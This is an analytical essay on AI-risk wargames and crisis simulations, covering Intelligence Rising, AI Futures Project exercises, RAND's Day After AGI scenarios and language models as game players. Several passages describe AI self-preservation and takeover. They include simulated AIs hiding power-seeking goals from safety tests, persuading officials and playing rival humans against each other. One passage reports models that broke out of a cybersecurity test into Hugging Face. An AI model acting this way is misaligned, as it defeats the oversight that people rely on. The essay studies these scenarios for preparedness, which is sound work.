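In Intelligence Rising, a team that deploys RTAI rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe, and earlier safety research improves its chances. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and one failure leads to a bad ending for everyone. This matters because more than one team often builds RTAI in the final turn, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues.

If *k* teams deploy and each system has a probability *s* of being safe, the probability that all of them are safe is *s*^*k*.

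| Teams that deploy | Each system 70% safe | Each system 80% safe | Each system 90% safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 49% | 64% | 81% |
| 3 | 34% | 51% | 73% |
| 4 | 24% | 41% | 66% |

If three deployers' systems each have an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is only 51 per cent. To raise that to 80 per cent, each system would need a 93 per cent chance of being safe. Extra teams add danger here even if every team takes as much care as it would have taken alone, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' race model they usually do so by making the winner less careful.

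Rolling separately for each system treats failures as independent. But developers often use similar methods, so a flaw in one company's system may also be in its rivals'. Teams in the game often steal each other's models, and a stolen copy should usually be safe only if the original is. The chance that all three teams' systems were safe would be 80 per cent if they were copies of the same system, 40 per cent if no two ever failed together, and somewhere in between for any other connection. A facilitator could allow for shared flaws by having teams with the same research share a roll.

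The rule also assumes that safe systems cannot contain an unsafe one. If any two safe systems could stop a third, three deployers would have a 90 per cent chance of a good ending, compared with 80 per cent for one deployer, so a government might want to help a second company catch up. Whether safe systems could contain an unsafe one in reality is an open question, but the designers have to choose an assumption before anyone plays.

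Under the existing rule, the deployers face a coordination problem. Suppose every team that deploys wins if all the deployed systems are safe, and each team values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's at 0.7. Each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If only one of three teams deploys, it expects 0.80 and the others expect 0.56 each. If all three deploy, each expects 0.51. All three would prefer a single deployment, but a team that is left out always gains by deploying too. Doing so cuts the chance of a good ending by a fifth but raises the value of that ending to the team from 0.7 to 1. A joint project with one system and three winners would give each team 0.80.

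Dice can also mislead players about how well they played. If three teams each reach 80 per cent safety, nearly half their games will still include a disaster, compared with 40 per cent for a single careless team whose system is only 60 per cent safe. Players who judge their decisions by the ending may learn the wrong lesson, so a facilitator should announce the odds before anyone rolls.

### A script or a player

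In a scripted exercise, the organisers decide beforehand what the AI does and when, and participants respond. In *Responding to the Unknown*, Tkeshelashvili and Tang (2025) describe one such session, held at a Washington symposium, that used their institute's research as background for a series of AI crises. Scriptwriters can spend weeks on an incident, ask experts to check it, and give it to several groups to compare their responses. But the AI cannot change its plans when participants find a good defence, and participants cannot prevent an incident already in the script.

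The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, instead has a player act as the AI in its tabletop exercise. The project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. According to the project's *About Us* page, the exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. The project has run it more than 30 times, with participants including congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

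The exercise starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, which the project published in 2025. An American company has just built an AI that writes code better than any human. China has stolen the model and is running its own copy, and AI is speeding up research on both sides.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a session with about a dozen people. Others played the American president, the president's chief of staff and the AI safety community, which was a single role. A facilitator from the project guided the session. Each half-hour round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable and better at training its successors.

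Other versions change the timetable and the roles. In *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, a local event based on the exercise, a month of game time passes every ten minutes. A Montréal group's announcement, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, describes a version that begins in January 2028 with an AI that codes as well as the company's best engineers. Its roles include the American government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, and the press and public.

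The organisers started the game in April 2027 because it was the last point in their scenario that felt anywhere close to a robust prediction. They thought governments were unlikely to intervene in a major way before then, and that no AI company was likely to be secure enough to keep China out. These are reasonable grounds for starting late, but a late start also makes cooperation harder. In Intelligence Rising, players had the best prospects when they built trust over several years. In this game, they begin after a major theft, with perhaps nine months until superintelligence.

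### Drawing the AI's goals

Adler, who played the AI, rolled dice to determine his character's values rather than choosing them himself. The resulting AI was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher who has also taken part in the exercise, describes a distribution that includes aligned goals (those that fit what people want), misaligned goals and combinations of the two.

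Drawing the AI's goals at random gives the other players a realistic problem. They have to look for evidence of those goals in what the AI does, while the AI player may have a reason to hide it. If the AI were always misaligned, experienced players would know to shut it down at once, and if it were always aligned, they could safely hand over power.

When a game draws the AI's goals at random, the odds its designers set affect how often the AI takes over. Suppose that misaligned AIs take over in 60 per cent of the runs in which they appear, and aligned ones never do. If half the draws produce a misaligned AI, there will be a takeover in 30 per cent of all runs. If five in six do, the figure rises to 50 per cent, even though the human players are no worse at preventing takeovers. Organisers who want to compare policies should therefore report results separately for each kind of AI, or give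 the AI the same goals every time.

Giving the AI hidden goals can also reveal weaknesses in how people test for them. In one of Kwa's games, the AI sought power but had some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed the power-seeking because they mainly looked for flagrant misconduct, which the AI would have avoided. Kwa knows of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, partly because realistic test situations are hard to build. A failed safety roll in Intelligence Rising could represent a missed flaw, but the players would not learn from it what they had overlooked.

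### How the exercise fed into AI 2027

The AI Futures Project says that more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people informed *AI 2027*. The scenario has two endings. In one, the race continues and the AI takes over, and in the other, the leading company slows down and regains control. In the exercises, players make their own decisions and can reach other outcomes.

Most runs end with the development of superintelligence. In some, governments fail to act, which leaves power with the leading company. The AI sometimes does what people intended. Every run includes cyberattacks. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and in a few runs the conflict grows into a world war.

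These outcomes cannot independently confirm the scenario, because the exercise takes its opening and the pace of AI progress from it. The fact that most runs reach superintelligence is therefore weak evidence of how soon it will arrive in reality. The exercises are more useful for showing how people respond once they accept that premise, although early runs also helped shape the scenario that later players read before playing.

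Another limit is that players may overlook some of the AI's options, and a scenario based partly on their games may then omit them too. In the slowdown ending, staff discover that an AI called Agent-4 is misaligned and cut off its copies' shared memory. A reader asked why Agent-4 had not already planted a backdoor, let a competitor steal it or leaked damaging information about its opponents. One of the scenario's writers replied that none of this had happened in their wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. The writer also thought some of these plans would be risky for the AI.

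### Two runs with opposite results

Kwa compared two runs, each of which gave a different country an unusually cautious and competent government. In the first, the United States led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the cautious power. It considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable, but it could not get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

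Kwa explains that the United States has more computing power and international influence, which give it more to bargain with. If talks fail, it can expect to win the race while accepting some risk of an AI takeover. China would do so badly without an agreement that it would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China made its own proposal, even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose the United States. Even if China led in safety work and put all its resources into catching up on computing power, it could still have nothing to offer an American government that did not fear a takeover.

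A simple calculation shows how much depends on that fear. Suppose a pause leads to safe AI with benefits worth 1, which the two states can divide. Without a pause, China gets nothing, and the United States gets everything unless the AI takes over.

| Risk of takeover, as the United States sees it | What the United States expects without a deal | Largest share it would leave to China |
|---|---|---|
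| 30% | 0.70 | Just under 30% |
| 5% | 0.95 | Just under 5% |
| 0% | 1.00 | Nothing |

China would accept a small share in any of these cases, so whether a deal is possible depends on the American view of the risk, not on China's caution. If a pause also harmed the United States, for example by delaying new medicines, a 5 per cent risk might leave no room for a deal either.

The two runs are not enough to separate this from the effect of which country leads the talks. The United States was powerful in both runs, but cautious in the first and unconcerned in the second. A run in which both governments were cautious and China made the proposal would help separate the effects, as would one in which a cautious China had more computing power. Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more aggressively even with what it had, by seeking a deal early, and wanted to try again.

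Two runs show that these outcomes are possible under the rules, but not how often they would occur. Even if humans and AIs were equally likely to win under both setups, one run of each would produce this pair of results a quarter of the time. The players' skill, the facilitator's rulings and the AI's goals may also have differed between the runs. Kwa's account of the bargaining is more useful than the results because later games can test it by changing one government at a time.

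### One AI or many

Designers of a game with an AI player also have to decide whether there is one AI or many. Most companies run many copies of a model, and each copy receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever operates it. In Kwa's second game, AIs with different system prompts often came into conflict. Part of the AI's goal was to follow its developer's written rules of conduct. The players used OpenAI's published rules, which put principles such as human rights first and the system prompt second. During a power struggle inside an American company, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the prompt.

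A commenter on Kwa's account expected thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, even if they were equally intelligent, and doubted that a few factions could represent them. An organiser replied that computing power was much more concentrated than that. Copies working for OpenAI made up 20 per cent of all AIs at the start and over half at one point, and their prompts made them work together. The five largest AI factions held about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The game therefore focused on a few factions and treated the others as minor actors.

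That simplification is reasonable if copies with similar instructions act together, but it leaves out cases where they disagree or where some warn people about the others. The organiser said the public's AIs had little effect on the outcome but might have mattered if there had been a pause. A game that leaves out the public's AIs could therefore miss one way a pause might help.

The number of AIs also affects cooperation between people. Kwa reports that the AIs used any conflict between humans to advance their own goals. In the dice design, rivalry is dangerous because teams hurry or several of them deploy. With an AI player, rivalry also lets the AI offer each side help against the other.

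### Playing something smarter than the players

Adler noted a problem with his role: "I'm not actually a superintelligence." He thought his plans were probably all worse than a real one's would be. The other designs also rely on human guesses about superintelligence. The designer who sets the odds of a safety roll has to judge whether people could control such a system, and a scriptwriter has to invent its actions.

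One remedy is for the AI player to state an aim, such as breaking into a laboratory, and for the facilitator to decide how well a more capable system would carry it out. The result then depends on how powerful the facilitator thinks such a system would be. Persuasion is especially hard to judge. Kwa found that AIs could in effect take over the world early in the game by persuasion, because once they were capable enough, every important person needed an AI adviser. They could also influence people to rewrite the rules the AIs followed, so even an obedient AI became dangerous. But he is not sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in these games.

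Facilitators also have little time to think. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* had played both The Endgame and an AI Futures wargame, and wished that the outcomes of creative strategies did not depend on a game master's quick, improvised decisions. The commenter thought they had learned about as much from The Endgame, which lasted an hour and a half, as from the AI Futures wargame, which lasted more than six hours.

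Designers can instead write down what the AI can do at each stage. In the test of The Endgame, players were unsure whether the AI team was a superintelligence or people misusing AI, and the game designer who attended suggests defining these stages in a second version. The AI players would mostly watch at first, then gain powers such as launching cyberattacks, persuading people, and controlling money or military units. Other players would not know how far the AI had progressed. By about the sixth level, it would be nearly unstoppable unless the whole world stopped everything else to fight it, and even that might come too late. These rules make rulings more consistent, but they also make humans likely to lose if they wait too long. The designer believes a real takeover would happen this way, but the game cannot test that belief because its rules already assume it.

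Another approach is to have several people play the AI. In The Treacherous Turn, a role-playing game, all the players jointly act as one misaligned AI, and the game master controls the humans who oppose it. Kokotajlo (2023) recommends the game for thinking like a misaligned AI in *The Treacherous Turn is finished! (AI-takeover-themed tabletop RPG)*. A group can think of more plans than one player can, but the game master has to run the humans' defence alone while keeping the game enjoyable for the AI's side. Since the AI is always misaligned, the game is better suited to finding plans of attack than to practising when to trust an AI.

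A commenter on the megagame proposal suggests having an online audience play the AI together. The audience could do far more at once than the human teams, which could imitate an AI's speed and ability to run many copies. But a crowd may have trouble keeping secrets or agreeing on a plan, while copies of one model might not. For its online version, described in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the AI Futures Project has considered having language models play the other characters.

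All these substitutes can make the AI too weak or too strong. If the AI loses, its players may have missed a plan that a more capable system would have found. A win using a plan that people could carry out with ordinary skills is a stronger warning, because a more capable AI could presumably use the same plan. If the AI wins because the facilitator allowed it extraordinary powers of persuasion, the result mainly reflects the facilitator's view. Organisers could check this by asking several people who had not seen the game to judge separately, from a written account, whether the decisive move would have worked.

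## Crisis exercises for government decision-makers

Most crisis exercises script the AI's behaviour and study how people respond to it. RAND's Day After AGI exercises ask officials and experts what they would advise the American president to do after a sudden development in AI. All the participants act for the same government, so the exercises can show what leads an American committee to favour racing China or cooperating with it, but not how China would respond.

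### How a Day After exercise works

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format of the exercises, which take two hours and need no preparation. Ten to 16 participants usually act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of cabinet secretaries and other senior officials who advise the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who leads the meeting. Participants represent the interests of their assigned departments but do not have to imitate any real officeholder.

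The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's, and has two turns:

1. An expert briefs the committee on the crisis and answers questions. The committee discusses what the United States should try to achieve, considers options from its fictional staff and recommends a response to the president.
2. The expert presents the next part of the script, which usually makes the crisis worse. The committee makes a new recommendation, then reconsiders its first one.

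RAND's analysts compare notes from several runs, looking for the questions on which decisions depended, the capabilities participants wanted, and the "playbooks" (response plans) they wished they had. In Bartels's terms, these exercises are mostly system exploration games. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI) to develop mainly through crises, so they want officials to think about some of those crises in advance.

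RAND had used the method before, for its report *Strategic Information Warfare*. In those exercises, security officials and people from the telecommunications and information industries worked through an invented crisis that combined attacks on information systems with a regional military conflict.

Short exercises are easy to repeat. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine AGI scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours and roughly 13 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now puts the number of runs in the hundreds. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

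### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario about a race with China. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for direct government support.

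The committee could not easily check either claim. Participants had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company had built AGI, which depended partly on how they defined the term. They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and they identified ways to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

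Participants' recommendations depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out in time only by bypassing its usual procedures. This belief also affected how seriously participants considered measures that would help American AI development but make relations with China less stable.

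Participants also disagreed about how much weight to give safety. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.

The two beliefs correspond to two quantities in RAND's race model, the advantage of finishing first over second and the shared harm from accelerating. A participant may think both are large. With the figures used earlier, a shared harm of 3 makes mutual restraint an equilibrium if finishing first is worth 8 more than finishing second, but not if it is worth 20 more. Two people who agree about the danger may therefore give the president opposite advice because they disagree about the value of finishing first.

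An entente also needs China's consent. Nobody in the exercise could reject an American offer, ask for more, or accept it and then cheat. Those who recommended acceleration did not face a Chinese government that sped up in response. Kwa's account of the AI Futures games suggests that American views of the risk may decide whether a deal is possible, and Two Moonshots examines those views closely. But Two Moonshots leaves open what Beijing would demand and whether it would trust an offer from a country whose company had just claimed AGI.

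The order of events may matter too. China appears to be pushing ahead in the first turn, and the United States appears to lead in the second. RAND could give some groups a version in which a Chinese company claims AGI instead. If those groups were much more interested in an entente, recommendations would depend on which country was leading as well as on beliefs about safety.

### An attacker nobody can identify

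In Robot Insurgency, the committee does not know at first whether China is an enemy or a possible partner. A cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones and robots, disrupted water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. A week later, in the second turn, the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. They have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

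Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants across all groups, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group had a single official among 12 people, and another consisted entirely of officials.

In all four runs, participants discussed who was behind the attack, because the answer determined what to do about China.

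| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Rogue AI | Quickly lock down networks to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

Participants thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China while seeking close cooperation with it. They therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would help no matter who was responsible for the attack, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might control.

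An invented example shows when a committee should take only no-regret measures. These measures score 0, and the right response to the real attacker scores 1. Cooperating with China when China was the attacker scores −1. Confronting China when a rogue AI was responsible scores −5, because it risks a war while the AI keeps spreading. If *p* is the probability that China was responsible, cooperation scores 1 − 2*p* on average and confrontation scores 6*p* − 5. The committee should cooperate if *p* is below 50 per cent and confront China if it is above 83 per cent. Between those values, it should take only the no-regret measures while it looks for better evidence.

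China would have to make a similar judgement about the United States. If each government had a 60 per cent chance of correctly blaming a rogue AI, and they reached their conclusions independently, both would be correct only 36 per cent of the time. Sharing evidence could bring that figure closer to 60 per cent, even if neither government became better at investigating attacks.

Participants in all four runs wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, for discussing rogue AI. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the attack. These aims could conflict, because China might see an American show of force as preparation for war. Participants in one run pointed out that a rogue AI might have compromised most telecommunications, so the two governments would need a line it could not reach.

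CSIS's *Red Kraken* recounts a smaller incident that has since made the scenario less hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had found internet access during a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI developers. OpenAI identified the models as its own, but the participants in Robot Insurgency had no such admission to rely on and wanted a quick way to find out who had made or owned an AI agent.

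### Whom to warn

RAND has also run an exercise on a "cyber surprise". In May 2026, officials from six federal agencies, senior congressional staff and leaders of AI laboratories took part at Sunnylands, a retreat centre in California. Sunnylands (2026) reports that the simulated crisis revealed shared concerns about how quickly AI was advancing and whether existing systems could keep up.

Three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France give a more detailed picture of the choices about disclosure and allies. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how groups of 15 to 20 officials acted as cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

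In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly supported and funded its developer, so acting against the company means admitting a failure and harming a national champion. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. Its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are open, so others can run it themselves, and controlling FlowGPT is no longer enough.

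This is a coordination problem between countries. A government that restricts its own developer bears the burden, but criminals can switch to a model from another country. All the governments might gain from common limits, but each has a reason to wait for the others. Because the exercise is scripted so that one country's controls fall short, it does not show how often this would happen.

The officials disagreed about whether to share intelligence on the threat only with a small group of trusted countries or more widely, including with possible adversaries. A wider warning could help more people protect themselves, but it could also show an adversary the weak points. Participants found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad warning or silence.

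They also concluded that international negotiations would be too slow during the crisis, and wanted agreements that could take effect quickly. They based this judgement on experience rather than on negotiations in the exercise, since everyone in the room acted for the same government. It is still useful evidence of what officials expect, which matters because a government may not start talks it expects to fail.

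*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, which causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Participants debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them. Restricting models works only if nearly all capable developers take part. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which a country can start building without its rivals' agreement.

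Companies may be able to coordinate without a treaty. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) suggest that large purchasers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business with AI developers. If a developer lost enough money by failing to meet that condition, it would no longer gain more from racing while others held back than from everyone holding back. They base this proposal on interviews and earlier research as well as five RAND exercises.

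### What a scripted second turn hides

In a scripted exercise, the second turn is the same whatever the committee recommended in the first. Suppose one committee in Robot Insurgency sends warships towards Taiwan, while another offers to share evidence with Beijing. Both then learn that a rogue AI is responsible and discuss how to cooperate with China. In reality, the first committee might find that China had mobilised too and no longer believed anything Washington told it. The scripted second turn doesn't show the consequences of that mistake or any benefit from the second committee's offer.

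A fixed script can also hide a success. If the cabinet in the European exercise spent the first turn seeking an agreement on open-weight models, the competitor would still release one in the second. Participants might conclude that diplomacy had been pointless, although the release was scripted and no agreement could have prevented it.

Organisers accept these limits because a fixed script makes runs easier to compare. If two committees give different advice, the difference cannot be due to the events, because both committees faced the same ones.

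A human rival can make moves that a scriptwriter would not anticipate. In a simulation at Georgia Tech, players representing governments, companies and other organisations received a report that AI-enabled pathogens were spreading across Central Asia. The player representing China quickly closed the country's borders and reimposed pandemic lockdowns, which caused confusion and economic instability around the world. The simulation's director, Parv Mahajan, said there was "no way I could have predicted that response". One player's choice is weak evidence of what Beijing would do, but it gave the other players a problem that the organisers had not planned.

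In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise about a crisis over Taiwan set in summer 2027. Members of two congressional committees played the American side against an AI agent. According to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026), they had to decide which transport networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that run them, and whether moving American forces would deter China or escalate the crisis. Reporters left the room before play began so that participants could speak more freely.

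Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target by placing three more tokens there than the other side. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. The Americans first spread their defences widely, and the agent concentrated its attack on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, the agent continued to attack ports and also attacked logistics software and the technology firms that connect shippers with their customers. In the third move, it attacked AI-based logistics software that the Americans had left undefended.

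The rules favour this kind of attack. If each side has 20 tokens, a defender that puts 2 on every target loses four targets to an attacker that puts 5 on each of those four. An attacker that sees the defences first can also choose the weakest targets. The agent's search for weak points therefore partly reflects the rules, and the targets that the lawmakers left open are more informative.

This rival responded to the Americans' moves only by attacking. It could not negotiate, for example by offering a ceasefire or agreeing to leave civilian ports alone, so the exercise could not test cooperation with it. CSIS considers the agent effective at imitating Beijing, but a record of past cyber operations is a better guide to where China might attack than to what agreement it would accept.

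### A Canadian workshop and the missing Chinese team

Countries that do not lead in AI face a different problem, because they cannot control whether the United States and China race. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five possible situations in 2030. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises these situations.

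| Situation in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI has barely advanced | Criminals and others misuse it | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Advanced AI, but not AGI | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | Cooperate to reduce the risk of conflict |
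| One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate to ensure that it serves humanity |
| One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent their development |

The last three situations all call for international cooperation, but at different times. Two powers with controllable superintelligence could still negotiate limits on its military use. If only one power had it, that power would have little reason to share control, so other countries would need an agreement before they knew who would develop it first. Countries would also have to agree to prevent uncontrollable systems before anyone built one.

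The recommendations go further than those from RAND's exercises. One is to prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the global risk tolerable. Another is that if the leading AI powers will not cooperate yet, other governments should prepare agreements those powers could join later.

This does not show that Canadian officials are more cooperative than American ones. The organisers chose the situations to draw attention to neglected dangers, and their initiative exists to promote international governance of AI. The recommendations also draw on background literature, and not every participant necessarily agrees with them. RAND's participants, by contrast, had to advise one president during a crisis.

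Neither RAND's exercises nor the Ottawa workshop had a Chinese team. Chinese and American researchers and policy specialists do meet in unofficial talks, known as "Track II" dialogues. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, these have covered loss of control over AI, AI-enabled cyberattacks and measures to build confidence between the two sides. But experts in a discussion do not have to decide under pressure whether to believe a message from the other government.

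A joint version of Robot Insurgency could test this. American and Chinese participants would sit in separate rooms, each group with part of the evidence about the attack, and exchange messages through the facilitator. Organisers could see whether each side shared its evidence and how long the other took to trust it. The participants might hide their real plans from each other, as their governments probably would in a crisis.

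### What the exercises have changed

The exercises have produced many recommendations. Some need only one government to act, while others depend on companies or a rival state.

| Recommendation | Source | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis | European exercises | One government |
| Assess quickly whether AGI gives a lasting advantage | Two Moonshots | A government, probably with AI companies |
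| Analyse AI attacks quickly and trace their source | Robot Insurgency | A government, AI laboratories and network owners |
| Shut down selected robots, vehicles and infrastructure | Robot Insurgency | A government, manufacturers and operators, some of them foreign |
| Set up a back channel on rogue AI | Robot Insurgency | The American and Chinese governments |

Participants often disagreed about the details. In Robot Insurgency, some suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, but participants in two runs raised concerns about security and civil rights. In the two runs where public messaging came up, participants could not agree whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some thought the emergency might require it, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

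American and European participants both wanted governments to be able to assess AI models for themselves. This agreement is more informative than a long list of missing capabilities and plans, because RAND designed its exercises to produce such lists. However, RAND's involvement in both sets of exercises may partly explain the agreement.

There is much less evidence that these exercises affect policy. Sunnylands reports that participants left its retreat with new relationships and a greater sense of urgency, but mentions no decision that followed. An exercise at the White House could influence policy more directly. According to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan organised a simulation in the Situation Room in 2022 that explored how an AI arms race with China might lead to trade wars, real wars or AGI. Sullivan also favoured tight controls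 on advanced chip exports, but the simulation's results are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it influenced that policy.

In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel resembles the back channel that participants in Robot Insurgency had wanted. But experts had also discussed confidence-building measures in Track II talks, so the resemblance does not show that the exercises influenced the decision.

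Smith and colleagues plan to run Robot Insurgency again with some of the recommended capabilities in place. One version might let participants trace the attack quickly, and another might assume that infrastructure is better protected. If committees that can trace the attack still confront China by mistake, faster attribution will look less valuable than it did after the first four runs.

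## Language models as players and referees

In the CSIS exercise, an AI agent played China in place of a human team. Language models can now fill almost any role in a game, including facilitator, and some studies have no human players.

### Why researchers automate games

Human games are slow, and there are few of them. The 43 games in the study of Intelligence Rising took place over almost four years. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* points out that the best players are often overbooked, and that flying them in for a one- to three-day game is expensive. A player's background, mood or urge to act can also affect the result. An article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks argues that even a well-funded programme could not play enough human games to separate all these influences.

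Suppose a designer wants to play every combination of five optional rules 20 times. That takes 640 games. If each game took eight people four hours, they would spend more than 20,000 hours in total. A program that played each game in a minute would finish in about 11 hours.

In the 1980s, RAND built a system in which either people or rule-following programs could play. These programs needed a fixed list of moves, whereas a language model can read about a situation and write its own plan. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) review 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames and classify them partly by how much creativity a game allows its players and its referees. They expect language models to match and eventually surpass human experts at strategic planning. They also call for more research into whether the models are safe and whether people can understand their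 reasoning, because military organisations already use the models in open-ended games.

### One turn of an automated game

Most automated games repeat the same steps:

1. The program gives each model a role, such as the leader of a country, and sometimes a personality.
2. It shows each model what has happened so far and asks what it will do.
3. Each model chooses a move or writes a plan.
4. A formula, a person or another model decides what the moves lead to.
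5. The program adds the result to the history, and the next turn begins.

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, built a program called Snow Globe that can run open-ended games in this way. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, explain that the referee model combines the players' plans into a story about the next month or year. The instruction "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to make it add events that nobody had planned, such as riots. The program can also keep a separate history for each player, so that some players know things that others do not.

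In one test, two models led invented countries that wanted the same province. Hogan and Brennen told each leader either to avoid war at all costs (a dove) or to pursue its country's aims even if that meant starting a war (a hawk). They ran each combination 20 times. Armed conflict broke out once with two doves, 4 times with a dove and a hawk, and 14 times with two hawks. The difference between 1 and 4 could easily be due to chance, but the rise to 14 is too large for that. The models were following their instructions, which is useful in a game, but the result does not mean that two real hawks would fight 70 per cent of the time. Hogan and Brennen also warn against relying on the exact frequencies.

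### Models in the race game

*Humans Are More Diverse* compares models with people in a much simpler game, the race that Fernández Domingos and Han had given to human players. It uses the same maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The main comparison covers Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano from OpenAI, and three of Google's Gemini Flash models. Several of these are small, cheap models rather than their makers' most capable ones. Each model played against a copy of itself.

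Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. The Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. The next table shows how the share of Unsafe choices changed with the maximum risk. The figures for people start from the second round, and each figure for a model comes from ten races.

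| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the risk was low and almost never did when it was high. On average it chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time, the same rate as a player who always chose it in one of the three groups and never in the other two. At each level of risk, two players who both followed that strategy would earn more together than two who did the opposite.

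But Opus 5 only had to cooperate with itself. A player that starts with Safe and then repeats its opponent's last move will never choose Unsafe against itself, but it will choose Unsafe in every round after the first if its opponent always does. These races are therefore weak evidence of how Opus 5 would treat a reckless rival.

### Extreme policies

Several of the models choose the same option nearly every time, or switch completely from one option to the other when the risk changes. People vary much more. The researchers grouped the records of 340 people and 420 model players by their choices and positions in the first five rounds, and found 11 common patterns. All 11 occurred among the people, but every Claude Opus 5 player and 93 per cent of the Claude Sonnet 5 players fell into the same two.

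Racing a model only against copies of itself leaves out cases that matter if models are to stand in for people. Suppose half of all developers are cautious and half are reckless. If they meet at random, half of the races will be between a cautious developer and a reckless one, and the cautious one risks losing because it held back. Races between copies of an always-safe model, or between copies of an always-unsafe one, would never include this case, no matter how many were run.

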